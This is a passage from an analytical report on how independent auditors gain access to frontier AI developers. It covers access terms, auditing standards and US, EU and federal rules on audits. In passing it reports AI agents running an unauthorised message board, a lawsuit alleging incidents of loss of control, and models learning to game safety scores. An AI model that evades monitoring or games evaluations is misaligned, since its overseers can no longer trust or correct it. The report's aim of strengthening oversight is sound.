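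To detect the kind of influence that METR admitted to, the reviewer would need more than the draft. The embedded team could keep a list of every criticism it removed or toned down and every redaction it chose not to contest, with its reasons. The reviewer could then check the list and say publicly whether any of these decisions changed the report's conclusions. The team could still leave a criticism off the list, but it would have to do so deliberately.

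## Can access terms be designed in advance, or do they follow from precedent?

A limit on how long an auditor stays, or a second reviewer who sees the private evidence, helps only if it is written into an agreement. Researchers and auditors have published detailed proposals for what such agreements should contain. Developers have mostly negotiated their own terms, one auditor at a time, and called many of the resulting arrangements pilots. An auditor that accepts poor access for a six-week pilot may be setting the conditions for years if pilot terms tend to carry over into later agreements. Otherwise, it loses little by starting small.

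### How early arrangements could harden

Social scientists call a process path dependent when early events, including accidental ones, have a lasting effect on its outcome. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard of the 1870s. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that typists stayed with it although a faster layout existed, and he gave three conditions for this: typists' skills were useful only on matching machines, the system became cheaper for each user as more people adopted it, and retraining was expensive. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for the faster layout was weak. An arrangement may last because it suits people well enough, so survival alone doesn't prove path dependence.

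The political scientist Paul Pierson applied the idea to institutions in 2000. Building on work by the economist Brian Arthur, he listed four conditions: high set-up costs, learning through use, gains from doing what others do, and a tendency to back whatever people expect to win. He added that in politics, people who gain power early can use it to shape later rules, and that mistakes are corrected slowly because people can't easily tell which institutions work.

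Pierson illustrated the process with an urn that holds one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles, but every final share is equally likely at the start. The first draw moves the expected final share of red from 50% to either 67% or 33%. The hundredth moves it by only about half a percentage point if the colours are roughly even. If access agreements behaved like this, the pilots of 2026 would affect the eventual terms far more than anything auditors negotiate in 2030.

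Pierson's conditions hold only partly for these agreements. Learning applies most strongly, since METR and Anthropic worked together better with each review. Developers face set-up costs, but these are small. For a long time, companies also gained little from doing what others did, because they could hardly copy confidential contracts. That changed in the autumn of 2026, when developers and auditors began to publish their main terms. Most agreements last only weeks or months, so they are much easier to change than a keyboard layout that a generation of typists has learned.

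### Designs written in advance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes the most ambitious design. It covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. For each, the auditor would check the company's claims and judge its practices against its policies, the applicable regulations and the industry's best practice.

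The auditor would look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because a model can do harm without reaching a customer. A single audit could still focus on one area, as long as the field covered the rest.

Audits differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust, and the paper grades them by four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the conclusions cover | Status in January 2026 |
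|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Best existing practice; recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public evidence and fewer of the company's own statements | Risks across the company, more fully | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer untested assumptions | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
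| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | The same full range | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors every AI agent its staff use. At the lowest level, an auditor might read the company's description of the monitor and test it on one system. At the next level, the auditor might also compare the monitor's logs with other records and interview people in several teams. At the highest level, the auditor would have to rule out hidden machines and forged logs, and nobody yet knows how to do that at a frontier developer.

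Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms of engagement, so that developers can't pick a favourable auditor. They want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Auditors would choose their own measures and adjust the scope when a new problem appears. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when those conditions were no longer met. For instance, a verdict on a monitoring system might expire when the company replaced the monitor.

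AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, is much more modest. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR helped launch the Forum. The invitation to the public launch, Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, promised a new standard for independent evaluations. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for these evaluations and includes a checklist for reporting whether an evaluation met them. Two of the conditions are that the developer had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator and that the evaluator disclosed potential conflicts of interest.

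The AI Evaluator Forum lists METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, an evaluation by Transluce, and SecureBio's principles as early uses of AEF-1. All three came from auditors, and none shows a developer adopting AEF-1 as the terms it offers everyone. So far AEF-1 has served mainly as a disclosure form, which an auditor can fill in even when the developer has refused its requests.

A disclosure form can miss conflicts of interest that its questions don't cover. Bak-Coleman writes that in METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job. The checklist covered only simultaneous employment, so the answer was "No". His source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures, so METR apparently disclosed more than the checklist required. He also notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, before Goodfire became an assessor at Anthropic's rival OpenAI.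 AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar the work. Medical journals have dealt with similar conflicts for decades, and one scientific journal he cites asks authors about the previous 48 months. The Forum could adopt a similar rule without waiting for any developer to agree.

The AI Evaluator Forum's public letter of September 2026 goes further than AEF-1 and applies specifically to auditors inside companies. Besides the conditions on money, editorial control and retaliation, the Forum asks developers to host several organisations and let them say where they disagree. It also asks that evaluators be able to speak directly to the company's board, and that redaction have a time limit and protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.

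Three days later, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommended that assessments start with three subjects: how a developer monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. The assessments would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

METR's October proposals, which Reuters summarised, included timely publication, private interviews and openness about limits. A warning about a model used only inside the company may come too late if the developer has already replaced the model. METR also proposed a method for alignment assessments, which Mother Jones describes as an attempt to understand the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. METR wanted a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and, according to thezvi, an analysis of internal incidents.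 Ideally, outside researchers could also run their own experiments with the company's training code and simulation tools.

### Three terms from 2023 to 2026

Following individual terms over time can show whether these designs or earlier agreements had more influence. Three terms that auditors care about are whether they can tell the public about redactions, whom they can talk to, and who decides what they investigate.

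| Arrangement | Telling the public about redactions | Contact with staff | Who set the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's pilots, 2023 | No right to disclose findings | A few contact people | ARC, with very limited access |
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, 2025 | METR saw the redactions and commented on them | Shared chat channel and one private interview | Anthropic's report set the subject; METR added follow-up questions |
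| METR's four-company assessment, early 2026 | METR disclosed that companies approved the non-public evidence | Mostly written answers, plus one researcher inside Anthropic | METR |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, July–August 2026 | No independent right to disclose redactions | Some technical staff, with escorts | One agreed subject |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack, July–August 2026 | The investigators described the redactions | Nine researchers | Seven agreed questions, six of them close to METR's proposal |
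| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Public challenges allowed | Open contact, which Anthropic encourages | METR, within the areas open to it |
| Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 | Apollo can explain their effect | Approved employees, on the record | Four agreed claims |
| Transluce at OpenAI, November 2026 | Transluce can say whether they affected its conclusions | Researchers selected by OpenAI | One agreed subject, OpenAI's alignment evaluations |

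A pilot probably set the pattern for redactions at Anthropic. In 2025 the company showed METR the text it planned to remove from its sabotage report, and METR told readers whether it thought the removals were appropriate on balance. A year later METR had a formal right to question redactions in public. In the four-company assessment, the companies had no editorial control beyond approving the non-public evidence, according to METR's posts on backlist. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that future assessments should have clearer disclosure standards than this pilot achieved.

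OpenAI's terms on what evaluators can say about redactions have varied between projects. In 2025, METR told readers what kinds of material it had left out of its GPT-5 report. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions after the summer pilot on monitoring, unlike in some earlier evaluations. In the same weeks, both organisations were also investigating the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI, and there they could tell the public how many excerpts they had wanted to print and how many OpenAI had allowed. The difference may be because the attack was already public, while the weaknesses in the monitor were not. The terms agreed in July did not carry over even to a project that began eight days later.

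Bargaining affected the result at Anthropic. Reuters reported that the company was still seeking strict editorial control ten days before it gave up any veto over METR's findings. Anthropic announced its terms the day after METR published its proposals. It can hardly have written those terms overnight, so METR had probably been asking for much the same things in private. The published proposals may therefore record what METR wanted from the negotiations more than they influenced the outcome.

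Auditors' contact with staff developed differently at each company. Anthropic allowed a chat channel and one interview in 2025, then open contact in 2026. OpenAI let auditors talk to escorts and some technical staff in the summer, then to approved employees in November. By then, the Forum had asked for candid one-to-one conversations and METR had asked for private interviews. OpenAI granted neither request in full, though assessors can ask it to approve more employees.

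Each developer's later terms resemble its own earlier ones more than any common standard, so precedent within each company seems to shape them. But OpenAI may always have been more worried about leaks than Anthropic, which would explain both the early and the late terms. If the cause is precedent rather than worry about leaks, OpenAI should keep its approved list even after its reasons for having one have weakened, for example after a year without leaks. Two companies and about eighteen months of formal agreements are too little evidence to settle this.

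Auditors' freedom to choose their questions has changed less obviously. In 2023 ARC could investigate whatever it liked about GPT-4, but had few means of finding answers. In November 2026 METR had far better means at OpenAI, but only within a single training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was narrower than METR had proposed. The footnote is evidence that a published design can matter even if a developer doesn't adopt it, because everyone could compare OpenAI's offer with METR's proposal, and OpenAI evidently felt it should explain the difference.

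The Hugging Face investigation came closest to adopting a published proposal, because six of its seven questions resembled those in METR's proposal. That proposal was only one day old, and the investigators included METR staff, who may have brought the questions themselves. OpenAI still left out the topics that would have taken longest to investigate or revealed most about its training.

Public pressure seems to have influenced whether developers accepted auditors more than it influenced the terms. Altman promised employee-like access while the Hugging Face attack was fresh news, and OpenAI named its assessors just after California sued it. According to ITPro, the state alleged 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Outsiders could easily see whether OpenAI had invited auditors, but not the talks over who could speak to whom.

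### Pilots or fixed minimums?

The case for pilots is that nobody knows enough yet to write good rules. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators in the Hugging Face case, makes a version of this argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could simply verify. She worries that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". A detailed standard written too early might require developers to hand over scores that models have learned to game, and companies would keep producing them long after they stopped being informative.

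The Hugging Face investigation supports her view. A list of required evidence written in June is unlikely to have included the agents' unauthorised message board, which turned out to be the investigators' best check on the transcripts.

The case for setting minimum access terms in advance is that auditors who negotiate separately have a reason to accept less access than they want. NPR describes evaluators as working without uniform rules in "a lopsided power dynamic". Suppose two auditors could do the same job, and each would prefer a contract that allows private interviews but would rather have one without them than no contract. If the developer offers a contract without interviews, each auditor has a reason to accept, because the other might take the job. If both had publicly committed to requiring interviews, the developer would have to allow them or go without an auditor.

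A pact like this fails if a third auditor will accept less, or if the developer loses nothing by going without an auditor. There are so few qualified auditors that they could probably keep to a pact, but no pact covers most of these terms. METR accepted a narrower assessment at OpenAI about a month after publishing its proposal. It may have been right to, since assessing one training run is better than assessing none, but a weaker party gives ground through concessions like this. Industry guidance doesn't help much either, because the Frontier Model Forum (2025) outlines practices for third-party assessment "where appropriate" and leaves developers to decide when that is.

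A developer that meets a minimum standard for access can refuse anything further and point to its compliance, so the minimum becomes the most that any auditor gets. Strict rules may also keep cautious companies out of a voluntary exercise. METR got four developers to join its first joint assessment partly by letting them leave quietly and, as METR wrote, by trying not to invite comparisons between them.

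The two positions are easier to reconcile if some terms are set now and others are worked out through pilots. Auditors could already reasonably refuse to work without the right to say that a passage is missing. That right doesn't depend on solving how to measure alignment, it reveals no secrets, and it was useful in every arrangement that allowed it. The same goes for the right to report which requests the developer turned down, and probably for some private contact with staff. Pilots are the best way to find out which checkpoints, logs or internal signals an auditor needs, provided the auditors can publish what they learned about their access.

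### Terms that both sides can revise

A review date is the simplest way to stop a pilot from becoming permanent by default. Some agreements already have something close to one. METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents has an eight-week term that the two sides can extend, and Transluce and OpenAI still have to settle the details of their follow-up in early 2027.

These dates prompt talks, but if the talks fail, the old terms may continue. A stronger clause would end a restriction on a fixed date unless the developer renewed it and gave a reason. For example, OpenAI's ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models could lapse six months after the assessment, or when OpenAI stopped using the model. OpenAI could still protect a product it was about to launch, but it would have to justify each renewal.

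Under default access, an auditor can see whatever a comparable employee can see, and the developer has to give a reason for each exception. Under OpenAI's terms, the auditor lists what it needs and the company decides. Anthropic's agreement with METR mostly uses default access. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), draft EU rules on official evaluations also include every level of access that a company gives its own employees. Apollo's agreement partly follows this approach, because OpenAI can withhold material only on three grounds. But one of those grounds is intellectual property, which could cover nearly everything of interest at an AI company.

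Written reasons are also useful as data. If every auditor published its refused requests, as Transluce has promised to do, and used a common format, the Forum could see after 20 or 30 assessments which refusals had most often prevented a conclusion. The Forum might find, for example, that refusals of access to training data mattered in half the cases and to source code in almost none. The pilots would then provide the evidence needed to set a better minimum, and AEF-1 already provides a form that could be used to record this evidence.

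If an auditor thinks a developer's reason for refusing access is poor, someone else has to decide. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, either directly or through OpenAI's executives, but the published terms set no deadlines. If the contact person, the executives and the committee each took ten working days, the dispute would take up the whole six-week pilot. A limit of two or three days per step would help, as would a rule that extends the assessment by the length of the dispute.

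Apollo's dispute with OpenAI in December shows the problem with improvising this. OpenAI's programme had a protocol for disputes, but the two sides still argued on social media. Arguing in public did draw attention to the scope, and an auditor may sometimes need to do it, but it also strains a relationship that has to last for months more. Readers would have learned more from a short public notice from the committee stating what Apollo had asked for and what OpenAI had decided.

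## What do laws and government agreements require of developers and auditors?

No American law in force in 2026 requires developers to give outside auditors access, so an auditor in Apollo's position can only complain publicly or to the company's board. Illinois will require outside audits starting in 2028. California will regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one, and New York dropped an audit requirement from its law. The European Commission can now evaluate models itself.

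### The Illinois audit

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. It covers any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later, the company must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.

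Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes this as an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations, but the Act limits the audit to the section on the developer's safety framework and related publications. The audit therefore doesn't cover the duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours or the whistleblower protections, which are in other sections.

The framework is a public document in which the developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must follow its framework, and the auditor checks whether it did, but the developer decides what the framework promises. If it promises to review 5% of its agents' transcripts every week, an auditor can find that it reviewed only 2%, but a promise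 to review transcripts "as appropriate" gives the auditor little to check. The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise less, although a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. For example, Goodfire could not audit Anthropic while Anthropic held a stake in it, but could still audit OpenAI. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is less clear whether Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would count as one.

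The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published under the Act. The Act doesn't mention testing models or interviewing staff. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Under strict limits like these, the Hugging Face investigators would have struggled to check whether their transcripts were complete.

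Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials who ask for access also get the report with redactions. The developer can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

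The Act gives the auditor no right to publish the report or publicly dispute a redaction, and it lets the developer impose confidentiality. METR has better terms in its voluntary agreement with Anthropic. An Illinois auditor could negotiate for similar terms, but the law wouldn't help it get them.

A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Only the attorney general can sue. The Act doesn't list a separate penalty for withholding a document from the auditor, so the attorney general would probably have to argue that an audit done without the document doesn't meet the Act's requirements.

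The whistleblower section protects certain employees who report dangers to state or federal authorities, or to people inside the company with power to act. It doesn't list outside auditors among the recipients, so an employee in Tomek Korbak's position could not rely on it to protect conversations with METR.

### California and New York

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and focuses on disclosure. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws, both about auditors.

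SB 813 creates a category of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must set the approval criteria by 1 January 2028. It must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free of the assessed company's control. It must also write procedures for suspending an auditor, for instance over a conflict of interest or a security lapse. Approved auditors can accept fees at market rates, as long as the fees don't depend on the findings. The law explicitly doesn't require developers to hire one of these auditors.

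Developers may still want an audit to the state's standards, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm can treat it as relevant, but not conclusive, evidence. California sued OpenAI in November over an alleged loss of control, so developers have reason to think about such evidence. The suit came too early for OpenAI to use an approved auditor's report, since the criteria aren't due until 2028. The suit may also expose more than a voluntary audit would, because the state's lawyers can ask the court to order OpenAI to produce records, which Apollo and METR cannot do.

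AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California without registering from 1 January 2029. Registered auditors can't negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would also have stopped them from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing anyone who had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version replaced these fixed periods with a general ban on interests and relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

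The rule on job talks addresses the kind of conflict that Bak-Coleman found in METR's November assessment of Anthropic, but it might not have applied to that assessment. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If the same definition applies to the register, it excludes most of the work that METR, Apollo and Transluce have done inside developers.

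New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the version signed in December 2025 required a yearly independent audit, but that amendments signed in March 2026 removed this requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* mentions the requirement only in the bill as introduced, so the two accounts may differ on when it was removed.

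The amended text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), still requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", though a developer could truthfully answer that none were. The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company that invented or seriously exaggerated an outside review could face a penalty.

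### The EU's two routes

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds that requirement for companies that sign its safety chapter, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Meta declined to sign.

Signatories to the Code commit to testing each model that poses systemic risks and to having qualified independent evaluators test it too. A developer can skip outside evaluation only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The developer sends its report on the model to the Commission's AI Office, with any available outside reports or an explanation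 of why there are none. Under the Code, evaluators should also keep control over publishing their findings, subject to their confidentiality agreements.

The Commission has a stronger power of its own under Article 92 of the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate a model when the developer's documents don't settle whether the company is complying, or when it needs to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power applies whether or not the developer has signed the Code.

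Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission could appoint METR or Apollo to evaluate a developer's model, but they would then be working for the Commission on its questions. Article 92 gives no additional access to an auditor working under its own agreement with OpenAI.

### The White House Accord and government testing

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding".

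The signatories of the White House AI accord agreed to four layers of control: safeguards on the models, an internal team that checks the safeguards, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording. The outside auditor or evaluator is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This is more useful than asking whether a model passes a set of tests, because it concerns what the company does every day.

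However, the clause doesn't specify how often the assessment should happen, what the auditor may see or whether the public will learn the result. It requires only one auditor, which the company chooses. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, and leaves the companies to work out standards in regular meetings. According to the accord, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

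Ignoring the accord would not in itself break any law, but state law may give it a little indirect force. Once the RAISE Act takes effect, a signatory that falsely told the public it had an outside auditor could breach New York's ban on misleading statements.

The government institutes also test models by agreement. CAISI inherited the non-binding memoranda that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024, and the UK AI Security Institute has no statutory right to demand access to a model. Developers have a reason to keep cooperating because both institutes can offer things that a private auditor can't, such as staff with security clearance and classified knowledge of threats.

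| Instrument | Who must be audited, and by whom | How often | Access | Who gets the results | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, by an auditor they choose | Yearly from 2028 | Materials "reasonably necessary" | Public, state agency and attorney general, all with redactions | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | Nobody; sets criteria for approved auditors by 2028 | Not specified | Not specified | Auditors report on their own methods to the state | No penalty |
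| California AB 1405 | Nobody; auditors must register from 2029 | Not specified | Not specified | The audited company | No duty on developers; auditors can lose their registration |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody; large developers disclose any outside evaluation | With each new model, from 2027 | Not specified | Public | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for failing to disclose |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories' riskiest models, by independent evaluators, with two exceptions | For each such model | "Appropriate" | AI Office | Harder to show compliance with the AI Act |
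| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Any general-purpose model, by the Commission or its experts | When the Commission decides | API, source code and other technical means | Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| White House Accord | Six signatories, by an auditor or evaluator they choose | Not specified | Not specified | Board committee | No legal penalty |
| CAISI and UK AISI testing | Developers that agree to it | By agreement | By agreement | The institute and the developer | No legal penalty |

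### What legal force changes in the bargaining

When audits are voluntary, a developer that rejects an auditor's terms can go without an audit and lose only some goodwill. Illinois will require a report signed by the auditor every year, so an auditor that doesn't get the records it asked for can threaten not to sign. The developer then has to give way or find another auditor before its deadline. The report must also describe the information the auditor reviewed, so readers should be able to see any serious gap unless the developer can justify redacting it.

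This leverage is limited if a more lenient firm is willing to sign. The Illinois penalties are also small. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of annual revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $600 million. A developer that thought a set of training records was worth $50 million to a competitor might rationally withhold them and pay the Illinois fine, though it would also have to consider the publicity of a lawsuit.

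Legal requirements also leave open what the auditor may see. Under the EU Code, a developer could argue that "appropriate" access means less than Charnock and colleagues' access levels suggest. In Illinois, what is "reasonably necessary" will depend partly on the developer's framework. If the developer promises there only to test each model for deception, the test records may be enough to show that it kept its word. If it promises that the tests will be good enough to detect deception, the auditor can reasonably ask for the model, its checkpoints and its raw chain of thought. The Act's only procedure for resolving such a dispute is a lawsuit by the attorney general.

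The draft EU rules that would give official evaluators the same access as employees are clearer. If the Commission adopts them, private auditors could cite them in negotiations. A developer that had already given the Commission's experts such access would find it hard to claim that it is technically impossible.

The Illinois audits may also never begin. Cooley reported in March that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. The Illinois Act also lets a developer comply through a federal regime instead, but only if that regime requires outside audits at least as demanding as Illinois's. The White House Accord doesn't qualify because it imposes no requirements.

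### Should audits be compulsory?

Critics of compulsory audits doubt that anyone knows how to do them yet. The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature because audit standards were not settled, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), a machine-written summary of a hearing. The Chamber represents businesses that would rather avoid new duties, but Ajeya Cotra, whose job is to investigate developers, also worries about settling on methods too early.

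Facebook's privacy audits show that an audit can meet a legal requirement and reassure the regulator but still miss the most important failure. In a 2011 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, Facebook agreed to have an outside firm assess its privacy programme every two years for two decades. It hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, which concluded in 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. Its review covered the months in which Facebook learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users.

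Illinois could repeat this mistake. Its Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which are well established for financial accounts but hardly exist for frontier AI. A large accounting firm could check a developer's documents against the developer's own framework, find them in order and sign the audit. Developers might then treat this as a normal AI audit and see less reason to host teams like METR's.

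Supporters of mandates reply that a developer can withdraw voluntary access at any time. SE Gyges makes this point about METR's position at Anthropic, and METR's access lapsed after its 2023 pilots without a public dispute. Jerry McNerney, the state senator behind SB 813, argues in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California had to act because the federal government was "unable or unwilling" to. The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor, backed both California bills as a "thoughtful and durable framework". Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the bills were a first step towards requiring audits, and predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

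The supporters are right that only a law can make a reluctant developer accept an auditor. The critics' objection applies mainly to laws that prescribe methods, and legislators can avoid this by requiring the audit but leaving the methods open to revision. SB 813 already requires the state to review its criteria regularly, and the Illinois agency will recommend changes to its Act every year from 2029. Letting auditors say publicly what they asked for and didn't get would be a useful change. The auditors at OpenAI and Anthropic have already obtained versions of this right, so developers would struggle to argue that it is unworkable.
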